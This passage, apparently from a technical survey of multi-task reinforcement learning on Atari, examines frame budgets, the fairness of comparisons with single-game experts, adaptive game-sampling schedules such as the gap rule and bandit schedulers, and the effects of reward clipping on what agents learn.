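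Frame budgets also leave out some of the computation used in training. *Mixture-of-World Models* trains a world model, a network that predicts what a game will do next, and trains its agent on those predictions. Each policy update uses 1,024 imagined sequences of 16 steps, and none of these roughly 16,000 steps count towards the official limit of 100,000 per game.

### Types of budget

Multi-task researchers have used several kinds of frame budget. The times in the table below are based on four frames per step, and the MMBench rows are based on an assumed equal split of the total among all 200 tasks.

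| Study | Steps per game | Play time per game | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espeholt and colleagues | 50 million | 38.6 days | 57 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 50 million on average | 38.6 days | 6 to 21 |
| *Mixture-of-World Models* | 100,000 | 1.9 hours | 26 |
| MMBench, 100 million steps | 500,000 | 9.3 hours | 200 |
| MMBench, 10 million steps | 50,000 | 56 minutes | 200 |

Espeholt and colleagues gave the multi-task agent as much data per game as the single-game experts had, which mainly tests capacity. If the agent does worse than the experts, the cause can't be too little practice. Either one network is too small for 57 games, or something goes wrong when it learns them together. Their agent reached a median of 59.7%, but Hessel and colleagues later reached 110.7% with the same number of frames and the same network design, mainly by rescaling the updates separately for each game (a method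 called PopArt). So the network was capable of a higher score, and much of the shortfall came from the learning rule.

Sharma and colleagues compare their agents with experts that trained for 100 million steps each, so a multi-task agent has half as much data as its experts combined. This tests whether joint training reduces the data needed. If the multi-task agent matched the experts, that would be strong evidence that it does. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the agent had less practice and also had to share its network across games. Comparing it with experts trained for 50 million steps each would separate the two explanations.

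The "half" is also only an average. Under the equal-episodes rule, the short game in the two-game example gets 9.1 million steps, 9% of what its expert had, and the long game gets 91%. Because the label depends on how long the experts trained, it is of little use for judging the amount of practice. At four frames per step, Sharma and colleagues' 50 million steps are the same 200 million frames per game that Espeholt and colleagues treat as a full budget.

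Atari 100k gives an agent only 100,000 steps in each game, so it tests how fast the agent learns at the start. The human reference players had a similar amount of practice, about two hours, so a score of 100% means the agent plays as well as they did. Joint training could help most here, since an agent with so little experience of each game has the most to gain from the others.

So far, one agent trained on all 26 games has scored about as well as 26 agents trained separately. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports a mean of 110.4% and a median of 37.7% for its single agent, against 114.2% and 42.5% for 26 networks trained separately with STORM, the method it builds on. Pu and colleagues report a higher mean for their single agent than for their 26 single-game agents, but again a lower median. Both comparisons are with single-game versions of the same method, and stronger single-game agents exist.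 With the same 100,000 steps per game, EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 242.8% and a median of 128.6%.

Earlier work on MMBench ran for 100 million steps in total across all tasks. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* cuts this to 10 million, on the grounds that long runs can hide whether a method learns efficiently or just trains for a long time. Its agent outperformed the earlier one at 10 million steps and in a longer test of up to 50 million. Ten million steps gives each Atari game about 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. This is half the Atari 100k allowance and mostly measures early learning. The 100-million version gives each game five times the Atari 100k allowance, but that is still a hundredth of what Espeholt and colleagues used.

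### Does an equal budget make a fair comparison?

The argument for equal budgets relies on several premises, most of which fail at least in part. The argument is that if a multi-task agent and an expert have both had 200 million frames of *Breakout*, any difference in their scores must come from joint training.

The frame count includes all the training but not the tuning. Espeholt and colleagues ran 24 copies of their multi-task agent to search for good settings, and judged them on the same 57 games that produced the final result. The experts all used one fixed group of settings, which came from tuning a different algorithm, A3C, with a small network on six games. The experts' frame count doesn't include that tuning either.

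On DeepMind Lab, better tuning accounted for more than half of the multi-task agent's final lead over the experts. When both used the best of 24 fixed settings, the multi-task agent scored 46.5% and the experts 44.5%. Population-based training raised the multi-task agent's score to 49.4%, which widened its lead from 2 points to 4.9.

Espeholt and colleagues could have tuned the Atari experts in the same way. A population of 24 for each of the 57 games would also use 274 billion frames. This would be a fairer test, and I expect it would remove at least some of the multi-task agent's wins in games like *Freeway*, where the expert scored nothing.

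Atari frames take little computing to generate, and most of the computing goes into updating the agent. *Mixture-of-World Models* takes about 3.5 hours of computing for each game's 1.9 hours of play. Limiting frames makes more sense for a robot, because each second of practice takes a second and wears out the machine. An agent can also make more updates from the same frames, which raised the newer agent's scores in the MMBench experiments without using more steps. Two agents trained on the same number of frames may therefore have used very different amounts of computing.

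A multi-task agent that gets as many frames of each game as a single-game expert trains on far more data overall. It sees 200 million frames of *Breakout*, like the expert, but trains on 11.4 billion frames in total across 57 games. If part of the network does a job that every game needs, such as finding moving objects, that part has trained on 57 times as many frames. Whether this is an unfair advantage depends on the question. Joint training is supposed to bring this benefit, so a researcher who wants to know whether joint training works should not correct for it.

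The number of weights, however, favors the experts. The deep experts of Espeholt and colleagues together have about 57 times as many weights as the multi-task agent. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, the 26 experts total 1,977.5 megabytes and the multi-task agent takes up 972.5, about as much as 13 experts. Both studies give each game as much data as its expert had, but the second puts much less pressure on the network to share weights between games, so a good score there is weaker evidence that games can share them.

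The IMPALA experts chose only from the actions that work in their own game, while the multi-task agent had to choose from all 18. The larger action set probably held the multi-task agent back, and its better tuning helped it, but the published scores don't show whether the two effects cancel out.

The experts' scores can also vary between runs of the same method. STORM originally reported a mean of 126.7% and a median of 58.4% on the 26 games. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports 114.3% and 42.5% from rerunning the official code. With the same frame budget, its multi-task agent's median is about 5 points below the rerun's and about 21 points below the original.

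Whether a multi-task agent beats the experts may depend on the budget, because a fixed budget compares their learning curves at a single point and the curves may cross. The multi-task agent might learn faster at first by reusing what it learns, then level off below the experts when its network runs out of capacity. It would then score higher than the experts at 100,000 steps per game but lower at 50 million. The order could also be reversed if the games interfere early on and the agent needs time to separate them. Scores at several budgets would show which happens, and collecting them takes no extra training because a long run passes through all the shorter budgets. Tuning for each budget would take extra runs, though, since the best settings for a long run are often not the best for a short one.

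## Sampling schedules that follow progress

An adaptive schedule changes each game's share of practice during training according to how well the agent plays that game. This is meant to avoid wasting frames. An agent learns *Pong* quickly, but a uniform schedule keeps giving *Pong* as much practice as a game the agent still plays badly.

Suppose three games take 10, 40 and 100 million steps to learn. If the agent divides its steps equally, it must continue until it has learned the slowest game, which takes 300 million steps in total. If it stops practising each game once it has learned that game, it needs only 150 million. This saving assumes that someone can tell when the agent has learned a game, and that the agent still plays it well after practice stops. The freed steps must also help the agent learn the remaining games, which they won't if the only game left is one it cannot learn. The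 calculation also assumes that each game takes a fixed number of steps, although practice on one game may help or harm another.

### Choosing the next game

*Online Multi-Task Learning Using Active Sampling* (Sharma and Ravindran, 2017) proposed giving more practice to the games an agent plays badly. Sharma and colleagues published the full Atari study at ICLR in 2018. Its agents all learn with A3C, the older actor-critic method, and differ mainly in the rule that picks the next game. The baseline uses the equal-episodes rule.

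**The gap rule.** Each game *i* has a target score $T_i$, taken from published results for single-task experts. The agent's current score $a_i$ is its average over its last ten training episodes of that game. The gap between the two is

$$m_i = \frac{T_i - a_i}{T_i}$$

An agent that scores nothing has a gap of 1, and an agent at the target has a gap of 0. After each episode, the probability that game *i* comes next is

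$$p_i = \frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{m_k/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how strongly the rule favours large gaps, and Sharma and colleagues use 0.05. They choose games uniformly for the first 4 million steps so that every game has recorded scores. The table shows the calculation for three games, using the study's targets and invented current scores.

| Game | Target | Current score | Gap | Gap / τ | Probability |
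|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 560 | 448 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Seaquest | 2,700 | 1,890 | 0.3 | 6 | 11.7% |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 720 | 0.4 | 8 | 86.7% |

Each extra 0.1 of gap multiplies a game's odds of being chosen by about 7.4. At a temperature of 1, the same gaps would give probabilities of 30%, 33% and 37%. These probabilities set each game's share of episodes, so a game with long episodes gets more frames than its probability suggests.

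**The bandit.** A bandit problem is named after slot machines. A player with many machines and unknown payouts has to divide the pulls between the machine that has paid best and machines that may deserve another try. Here each game is a machine, and its payout is the agent's gap in that game. The scheduler always picks the game with the highest value of

$$\bar X_i + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\max(\bar X_i(1-\bar X_i),\ 0.002)\ \ln \sum_k n_k}{n_i}}$$

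$\bar X_i$ is the average gap in game $i$, with older episodes counting for less, and $n_i$ is the number of episodes of that game, discounted in the same way. The square root is a bonus that grows while the scheduler rarely picks the game. The discount is 0.99 per episode, which gives an effective window of about 100 episodes, and β is 0.25.

**The learned schedulers.** Sharma and colleagues also trained a second, small network to pick the games. Its input is the share of episodes each game has had so far, the probabilities it gave last time and the game it picked last. It does not include the agent's scores, which affect the scheduler only through its reward for picking game *j*:

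$$\lambda m_j + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i \in \text{worst 3}} (1 - m_i)$$

The first part rewards picking a game with a large gap. The second part rewards good play in the agent's three worst games, and λ sets the balance. (In the study's pseudocode the second part has the opposite sign and grows as the worst games get worse, a discrepancy that anyone rebuilding the method would have to resolve.)

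An episode lasts about 1,000 steps, so this scheduler makes only around 300,000 decisions in 300 million steps, which limits how large a network it can train. A finer version picks a game every 20 steps and makes 15 million decisions. It needs a target for each 20-step stretch, and Sharma and colleagues had to train single-task networks to get these targets. They set each target to an average over the whole episode, which works poorly for games where all the points come in one part of the episode.

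### Results on the seven sets

The agents trained for 300 million steps on six games, half of what six separate experts used in total, and for 1.05 billion steps on the 21-game set. Each score below is the fraction of the target score that an agent reached, capped at 1 for each game and averaged across games.

| Set | Games | Uniform | Gap rule | Bandit | Learned, per episode | Learned, every 20 steps |
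|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT1 | 6 | 0.316 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.795 |
| MT2 | 6 | 0.398 | 0.601 | 0.506 | 0.585 | 0.463 |
| MT3 | 6 | 0.337 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.591 | 0.551 |
| MT4 | 8 | 0.295 | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.963 | 0.822 |
| MT5 | 12 | 0.260 | 0.650 | 0.673 | 0.587 | 0.128 |
| MT6 | 12 | 0.286 | 0.741 | 0.756 | 0.730 | 0.294 |
| MT7 | 21 | 0.308 | 0.607 | 0.375 | 0.648 | 0.287 |

The gap rule beats the uniform baseline on every set and averages 0.71 across the seven sets, against the baseline's 0.31. It leads by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.46 on MT2, MT3 and MT6, which share no game with the tuning set. Sharma and colleagues say their main methods more than double the baseline's score. They do so in 14 of the 21 comparisons, but on MT2 the best method scores only 1.5 times as much as the baseline.

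More elaborate schedulers did not reliably do better. The gap rule has one main setting to tune and came first or second on six of the seven sets. The per-episode learned scheduler scored highest on the 21-game set, where the bandit did badly. Sharma and colleagues suggest this is because the learned scheduler is less rigid. The bandit may also have too little data per game, since its memory of about 100 episodes holds only about five for each of the 21 games. The 20-step scheduler fell below the baseline on two of the larger sets. The published averages are reported without the spread between repeated runs, so small differences between the adaptive methods are weak evidence that one is better.

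### How much the trained networks share

Sharma and colleagues argue that their network did something better than keep six separate skills in one set of weights, though that could also have been enough to do well on the six games. They base this on two tests of the 256 neurons in its recurrent layer.

One test counted the games in which each neuron was active. Each agent played ten episodes of every game, and a neuron fired when the absolute value of its output was at least 0.3. A neuron counted as active in a game if it fired in at least 1% of the steps. A large fraction of the adaptive agents' neurons were active in many games, while the baseline had a larger share that were active in only a few. But a neuron can be active in a game without affecting how the agent plays it.

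In the other test, Sharma and colleagues measured that effect directly by forcing one neuron's output to zero, replaying the games and recording the percentage change in each score. They rescaled the changes for each neuron and took their variance across games. A low variance means the neuron matters about equally in every game. The adaptive agents had many more low-variance neurons than the baseline.

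The rescaling weakens this evidence because a neuron whose removal changes all six scores by 0.1% looks as shared as one whose removal changes them all by 50%. Atari scores also vary by chance between episodes, and chance changes across all the games can look like sharing too. The baseline scored zero in one of the six games, so no neuron could matter there. The difference between the agents may therefore partly reflect how many games each had learned.

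In a third experiment, each game had its own final output layer. The agent trained with the gap rule then scored 0.771, 0.525 and 0.385 on the three six-game sets, compared with 0.799, 0.601 and 0.646 with one shared output. Separate outputs should have helped if the games interfere with each other mainly at that layer, but scores fell on all three sets.

### Do targets measure room to learn?

The gap rule uses the agent's distance from a target score to estimate how much it can still learn. This fails when the target is too low. The target for *Enduro* was 0.77 points because the expert that supplied it had learned almost nothing, so the schedule counts the game as learned once the agent scores a single point.

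On MT4, the set with *Enduro*, the uniform agent averaged 132 times the targets before capping. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to *Enduro*, which took up much of the agent's practice. The average implies an *Enduro* score of roughly 800 points. The gap-rule agent averaged 3.5 times the targets, so it can't have scored more than about 17 points in *Enduro*. The capped average gives both agents full marks for the game. The target for *Kangaroo* was 26 points, but the multi-task agent of Espeholt and colleagues later scored 8,241.

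So part of the adaptive agents' lead comes from using the same targets to schedule the games and to score the results. This doesn't explain the whole lead, because the gap rule also beats the baseline on the uncapped average in the other six sets.

Another objection is that somebody must already have trained experts to supply the targets, and counting their 600 million steps for six games would eliminate the saving. Sharma and colleagues reply that published scores can be used without training new experts, and they tested three alternatives.

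- **Doubling targets.** Every target starts at 1 and doubles whenever the agent reaches it. The bandit then scored 0.661 on MT1, against 0.779 with the experts' targets and 0.316 for the baseline, but it failed to learn two of the six games.
- **Human targets.** With human scores as targets, the bandit scored 0.616 on MT1. It learned nothing in two games and was at best mediocre in three others.
- **Twice the experts' scores.** The gap rule improved from 0.601 to 0.630 on MT2 and from 0.646 to 0.725 on MT3.

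The doubling method shows that an agent can train without outside targets, though with some drawbacks. Doubled targets are a crude measure of how much an agent can still learn. An agent that levels off just under 1,024 points has a target of 1,024 and a gap near zero. If one lucky episode reaches 1,024, the target becomes 2,048 and the gap jumps to about 50%, though the agent has no more to learn than before.

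The test with twice the experts' scores says nothing about wrong targets. If every target doubles, the new gap is

$$m_i' = 1 - \frac{a_i}{2T_i} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m_i}{2}$$

Doubling every target is equivalent to raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.1, because the constant half cancels out of the probabilities. The improvement means MT2 and MT3 suited a gentler schedule than MT1. The score fell in the test with human targets, which is more informative because it changes some targets more than others.

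### Games that absorb the frames

Even with a perfect target, the gap measures only how far the agent has to go. Suppose an agent has a gap of 0.2 in one game and closes it by 0.05 every 10 million steps, while in another game it has a gap of 0.9 and hardly improves. Practice is more useful in the first game, but the gap rule makes the second about a million times as likely to be chosen.

A game that the agent cannot learn can take up almost all of the training episodes. If one game out of six is stuck at a gap of 1 while the other five are at 0.5, it gets 99.98% of the episodes. The bandit has the same weakness, since it also favors games with large gaps. Sharma and colleagues' results do not test this properly, because their sets leave out the four rare-reward games. In their human-target experiment, the agent failed to learn two games and was mediocre at three, which would be consistent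 with a schedule that gave some games too few episodes.

Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, derive nearly the same rule from the aim of minimizing the largest gap. Pursued strictly, that aim would put all the practice into the worst task. They add a penalty for moving away from uniform sampling, which makes the best probabilities proportional to $e^{\eta m_i}$, the gap rule with η = 1/τ. A researcher who cares about the agent's worst game therefore has a reason to use the gap rule, while one who cares about the average should put frames wherever they raise the score fastest.

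Another rule favours the games whose scores are changing fastest, but it can also fail. Corrado and colleagues tested it on six simulated bodies that learn to move. Learning on the humanoid starts slowly, so the rule gave it little practice, and the agent learned it more slowly than under uniform sampling. On 50 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, the rule did no better than uniform sampling. Both rules use a proxy for how much the next million frames will help, which nobody can observe.

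Another remedy is to limit how long the agent practises a task without progress. *Hard Tasks First* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2024) prioritises difficult tasks and resets key parts of the network from time to time to counter the network's bias towards simple solutions. As Corrado and colleagues describe the schedule, the agent practises a few unsolved tasks with the lowest returns. It drops a task when the return passes an upper threshold, and sets it aside if the return has not passed a lower threshold after a fixed number of steps. Late in training, it samples uniformly from the tasks it set aside. This limits the frames spent on a game the agent cannot learn, but a researcher has to choose two thresholds for every task. Cho and colleagues report large gains on Meta-World, but neither they nor Corrado and colleagues tested the schedule on Atari.

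### Does a learned game stay learned?

Networks often get worse at tasks they are no longer trained on. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Speckmann and Eimer (2025) trained an agent on a small grid maze until it succeeded 80% of the time. They then trained it on an empty grid until its success in the maze fell to 10% or less, and repeated the cycle. The agent forgot the maze and relearned it every time. Forgetting took longer with each cycle in six of ten runs and did not slow down in the other four.

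They then compared schedules on 15 grid tasks. Two came from methods for timing flashcard reviews, and one favoured tasks in which the agent's value estimates were most wrong. The last had the highest final average and varied least, but all the schedules' results overlapped, and random choice came close on average. Tasks also affected each other unequally. Practice at unlocking a door helped with a related key task more than practice at the key task helped with unlocking the door. A schedule that scores each task separately cannot use this effect. These small grid worlds are far simpler than Atari games, but the results give reason to doubt that a learned game needs no more practice.

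The gap rule gives some protection against forgetting, because a game that the agent forgets should show a larger gap and get more practice. But the recorded score changes only when the agent plays the game. Suppose one of six games has reached its target and the other five have gaps of 0.4. The rule then picks the learned game about once in 15,000 episodes. If the gaps stayed like that, the ten-episode average would take 150,000 episodes to refresh, half of a 300,000-episode run, and the agent could forget the game long before the schedule responded. In the same situation, the bandit's bonus prevents this by returning the agent to the learned game roughly every 600 episodes.

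A regular minimum of practice may not be enough either. Corrado and colleagues reran the schedule of Cho and colleagues, giving each task at least a quarter of its uniform share of practice. On several Meta-World tasks, performance still collapsed after the schedule marked the task as solved and shifted practice to other tasks, and the agent had to learn it again. Cho and colleagues designed their schedule for agents that store and reuse old experience, while the rerun used a method that learns only from fresh play. Sharma and colleagues used A3C, which also learns only from fresh play, so their agents faced the same risk.

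### More practice or better timing?

An adaptive schedule changes both how much practice each game gets and when it gets it, and Sharma and colleagues' comparison does not separate the two effects. Their baseline also gives more practice to games with long episodes. A baseline that gave every game equal frames, or fixed shares that favoured the hard games, might have performed closer to the adaptive schedule.

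One way to separate the effects would be to record the share of frames each game received in an adaptive run, then train a new agent with those shares held constant throughout. If the new agent did as well, the benefit would come from the shares alone, but if it did worse, the timing would matter too.

Corrado and colleagues compared their schedule with uniform sampling that gave the neglected tasks more weight in the network's updates. Agents learned from fewer steps with the schedule, so extra practice on a hard task helped more than extra weight on the same amount of practice. The researchers also trained a separate network on each of four small mazes, so that nothing could pass between tasks, and agents still learned fastest with the schedule. An adaptive schedule can therefore raise scores without any sharing, so a higher multi-task score from a better schedule is not evidence of more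 sharing between games.

### T3S and Dynamic Parameter Scaling

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *T3S*, combine the gap with the speed of learning. If $\rho_i$ is the agent's success rate in task *i* and $\Delta\rho_i$ is its recent change, the probability of practising the task is

$$p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1-\rho_i}{\tau}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{-\Delta\rho_i}{\tau}\right)$$

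where softmax is the same exponential formula as in the gap rule. The speed term favours tasks with slow progress, the opposite of the rule that follows the fastest-changing score. It also reacts at once to forgetting, because a falling success rate makes $-\Delta\rho_i$ positive. However, it makes the problem of unlearnable tasks worse, since a task stuck at zero scores high on both terms. As protection against forgetting, the updates draw on stored experience that usually covers all the tasks.

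Yu and colleagues tested T3S only on Meta-World. On ten tasks with varying goals, the success rate was 0.80 with the scheduler and 0.72 with uniform sampling. It was 0.76 without the gap term and 0.78 without the speed term. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the standard deviations reach 0.06 for uniform sampling and 0.11 for the version without the gap term, so it is uncertain which term matters more. On ten tasks with fixed goals, adding the scheduler to two other methods raised their success rates from 0.65 to 0.73 and from 0.67 to 0.79.

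Dynamic Parameter Scaling, an optional training method for ScaleZero, goes further by stopping practice altogether. Pu and colleagues set a threshold for each task, and once the agent passes it, the task gets no more play and no more updates. To keep old skills safe, they also freeze the weights that hold them:

1. The whole network trains on all the tasks for 10,000 iterations.
2. The weights learned so far are then frozen, and the network gains an adapter, a small set of new weights that adds a correction to the old ones.
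3. The adapter trains on the unsolved tasks. The stage ends when the agent has solved a set number of further tasks or has used up 5,000 iterations.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to four stages.

At stage *s*, a weight matrix of the network is

$$W^{(s)} = \alpha_0 W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{s} \alpha_j B_j A_j$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen original, each product $B_j A_j$ is one adapter, and the α's are scaling factors that stay between 0.8 and 1.2. Freezing does not fully guarantee that a solved task stays solved. The newest adapter is part of the matrix for every task, and the scaling factors of the older parts continue to change, so the network's behaviour in a solved task can drift. The pseudocode would return a task to practice if its score fell below the threshold, but that works only if somebody keeps measuring the score.

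With this method, ScaleZero matched single-task agents in 28.5% fewer steps than it otherwise needed. Pu and colleagues measured this on 18 DeepMind Control tasks with simulated bodies, not on Atari. The comparison changed both the schedule and the network, so dropping solved tasks may not account for the whole reduction.

A schedule that saves frames by dropping solved games will probably help less on Atari than on the control tasks. The control tasks have a top score of 1,000, which makes it easy to tell when one is nearly solved, and the agent reached at least 900 in about half of them. Most Atari games have no maximum score. A threshold could be set at human level instead, but few games would pass it, since ScaleZero's median in the 26 games of Atari 100k is only 16% of the human score.

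## Reward clipping

A sampling schedule sets how many frames each game gets, but how far each frame moves the shared weights depends on the size of the errors, and so on the points the game awards. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports highest possible scores ranging from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*. The usual way to reduce these differences is reward clipping, which changes the rewards before the agent learns from them.

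### The rule and the reason for it

Mnih and colleagues introduced the rule with DQN in 2013. During training, every positive reward becomes +1, every negative reward becomes −1, and zero stays zero:

$$\tilde R_t = \text{sign}(R_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the game's own reward and $\tilde R_t$ is the reward the agent learns from. Later papers usually describe the rule as clipping rewards to the range −1 to +1, which is equivalent for Atari because scores change by whole numbers. Tests still use the game's original score.

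Mnih and colleagues wanted one learning rate for every game. The learning rate scales each update, so the weights change in proportion to the learning rate times the error. A rate that suits *Pong*, where errors are around 1, would move the weights about 1,000 times as far in a game with errors around 1,000. Steps that large can destroy what the network has learned. A rate small enough for the second game would make learning in *Pong* extremely slow.

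Clipping puts a ceiling on the problem. If no reward is larger than 1, the return cannot exceed

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100 at a discount of 0.99, whatever the game. (At 0.9999 the ceiling is 10,000, so clipping offers less protection to agents that look further ahead.) Mnih and colleagues acknowledged a cost: the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

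### Counting rewards instead of points

With clipped rewards, the agent maximises the number of times it scores rather than its total score. If a game also has negative rewards, the agent maximises the number of gains minus the number of losses, so one small gain cancels one large loss.

*Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) illustrates the problem with the standard example, *Ms. Pacman*. A pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1. If the agent has time to eat either two pellets or one ghost, clipping makes the pellets the better choice. The agent trained on clipped rewards ate pellets and never chased ghosts, while an agent trained on the real points did chase them and scored higher.

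In *Bowling*, clipping can make bad play earn more reward than good play. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that the agent learns to avoid strikes and spares. By their account, ten strikes in a row bring one reward of 300 points, which is clipped to 1. A player who knocks over one pin with each of 20 throws scores only 20 points, but the clipped rewards add up to 20.

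In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) name *Bowling* and *Skiing* as games that clipping can make impossible to solve. In *Skiing*, the agent receives a large negative reward at every step. Clipping turns each of these rewards into −1, so the total depends only on how long the run takes.

The effect of clipping is less certain in *Kangaroo*, where the agent trained by Toromanoff and colleagues collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. They mainly blame poor exploration, but suggest that clipping may contribute, since a larger reward for changing level would count no more than a small one.

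Clipping also hides information about the game. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations but look the same to the agent after clipping.

A multi-task agent may therefore have a low human-normalised score in *Bowling* because it was maximising clipped rewards rather than the game score, not because of interference or a lack of capacity. Comparing the agent with a single-task expert that also trained on clipped rewards, rather than with a human, removes much of this problem.

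### What clipping leaves unequal

Van Hasselt and Hessel write that clipping works by "roughly normalising the expected rewards", which is true of the size of individual rewards. Returns still differ in size between games because they also depend on how often rewards arrive. Games with larger returns produce larger updates, so they have more influence on the shared weights.

Suppose one game gives a reward of +1 every 10 steps and another gives +1 every 500 steps. The second game is not far-fetched, since rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge* can be several hundred steps apart, according to Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*. If a reward arrives every *k* steps, and a reward *k* steps away counts for $\gamma^k$, the return just after a reward is

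$$\gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \gamma^{3k} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}$$

With γ = 0.99, the return is 0.904 / 0.096, or about 9.46, in the first game and 0.00657 / 0.99343, or about 0.0066, in the second. The first return is about 1,400 times the second, although every reward in both games is 1.

The gap is at its widest just after a reward. It is smaller at other moments.

| Moment | Reward every 10 steps | Reward every 500 steps | Ratio |
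|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a reward | 9.46 | 0.0066 | 1,430 |
| Average over all steps | 9.90 | 0.198 | 50 |
| One step before a reward | 10.35 | 0.997 | 10 |

(The formal definition of the return leaves the first step undiscounted. This raises every return in the table by 1% and does not change the ratios.)

The ratio of the average returns equals the ratio of the reward frequencies, so 50 is the fairer summary of the difference between these games. The figure of 1,400 applies right after a reward in the sparse game, when the next reward is so far off that it adds almost nothing to the return.

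Clipping can even create a gap between games' returns. If the sparse game gave 50 points every 500 steps and the other gave 1 point every 10 steps, their average returns were equal before clipping. Clipping each reward to at most 1 makes the other game's average return 50 times the sparse game's.

In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) measured how much gradient sizes still differ between games after clipping. They trained a separate network on each of the 57 games and recorded the size of the gradient, which determines how far an update moves the weights. They took the median size for each game and compared the largest and smallest medians within the range that covered 95% of the games. Without clipping, the largest was more than a million times the smallest. With both rewards and errors clipped, it was still almost 10,000 times the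 smallest.

### Shared weights and a moving gap

When each game has its own network, small returns mostly slow learning. A researcher can raise the learning rate for a game with sparse rewards, and the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, often makes a similar adjustment automatically. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, which cancels much of any constant difference in gradient scale between games.

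In a multi-task agent, one running measure covers all the games, so it scales their updates by the same factor and doesn't change the ratio between them. Suppose the two games in the table each supply half of every batch, and their updates are proportional to their average returns. The sparse game then supplies 1 part in 51, or about 2%, of the total change. Raising the learning rate 50-fold would help the sparse game but make the other game's updates 50 times too large. The assumption that updates are proportional to returns holds best early in training, when the critic's estimates are near zero and the error is almost the whole return. Later, the errors also depend on how well the critic predicts each game's returns.

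The imbalance can be larger in the lower layers of the network, which games are most likely to share. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that with plain gradient descent on squared errors, doubling the size of the targets quadruples the updates to these layers, because the error doubles and so do the output weights that multiply it during backpropagation. If each game has its own critic output, a 50-fold difference in returns could become a 2,500-fold difference in the critic's updates to the shared layers.

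Schaul and colleagues' experiments indirectly support the distinction between separate and shared weights. They trained one network per game for 1 billion frames. When the network had a single head, meaning one set of value estimates, dividing the errors by an estimate of their typical size made no meaningful difference to the scores. They attributed this mainly to the Adam optimizer. When ten heads shared the rest of the network and learned from clipped and unclipped rewards at five discounts, the same rescaling greatly improved scores. The ten heads learned from the same game, so this is not a multi-task result, but the difficulty is similar because several learning problems of different sizes compete for the same weights.

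*ARROW* (2026) describes the problem in an agent that learns six Atari games in sequence while also training on a memory of earlier games. With unclipped rewards, the games with the highest returns dominated the updates, and learning suffered on the others. *ARROW* therefore multiplies each game's rewards by a fixed factor, from 0.001 for *Crazy Climber* to 1 for *Boxing*. Unlike clipping, this keeps a ghost worth more than a pellet. But the factors come from single-task training on every game and stay the same while the agent improves.

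The gap in returns between games changes as the agent learns. If the agent learns to earn a reward every 50 steps in the sparse game, its average return rises from 0.198 to 1.98, and the gap shrinks from 50-fold to 5-fold. A correction factor of 50, chosen at the start, would now make that game's returns 10 times too large. The gap can also widen if the agent improves first in the game that already gives frequent rewards. That game's updates would then grow further, which may leave even less of the network's capacity for the other games.

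Hessel and colleagues conclude that nobody can set the right scale in advance, because it depends on the agent's skill as well as on the size and frequency of the rewards. Their agents with and without PopArt, the game-by-game rescaling, both trained on clipped rewards, so the gain from PopArt was in addition to any effect of clipping.

### The case for clipping

Clipping takes one line of code, has no settings to tune and is hard to beat when each game has its own network. Sullivan and colleagues tested it on all 57 games with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. They added five techniques from DreamerV3, an agent designed to work across very different tasks with the same settings. One of these techniques compresses the critic's targets with a logarithm. Without clipping, the five together recovered most, but not quite all, of the performance of ordinary clipped PPO. Adding them to clipped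 PPO made little difference.

Clipping also protects against faults in the games. The score counter in *Asterix* has six digits, so it returns to zero at 1 million points and the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000, which clipping reduces to −1. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in *Video Pinball* and *Defender*.

The main defence of reward clipping is that in many Atari games, agents that score often also score highly. In *Pong*, every reward is already between −1 and 1, so clipping changes nothing. Schaul and colleagues likewise find that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, suits the design of many of the games. When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with PopArt in single-game agents, the median score across the 57 games rose by only 0.4 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between games. Scores improved dramatically in *Centipede* and *Gopher*,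 and fell substantially in *Video Pinball* and *Star Gunner*.

Clipping helps in *Time Pilot* even though the game's rewards differ in size. The agent trained on unclipped rewards learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game on to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount of 0.99, which makes both agents consider only the next dozen seconds or so.

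All of these comparisons use one network per game. They show that clipping is a good way to make one learning rate work across games, as Mnih and colleagues intended, but they do not test whether clipping balances games within a shared network.

Clipping is still in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of −1, 0 and +1 and reports the real scores. Several large single-game agents, including Agent57, have moved to a different approach, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They learn from the real rewards and compress the action values instead, usually with a function that Pohlen and colleagues proposed:

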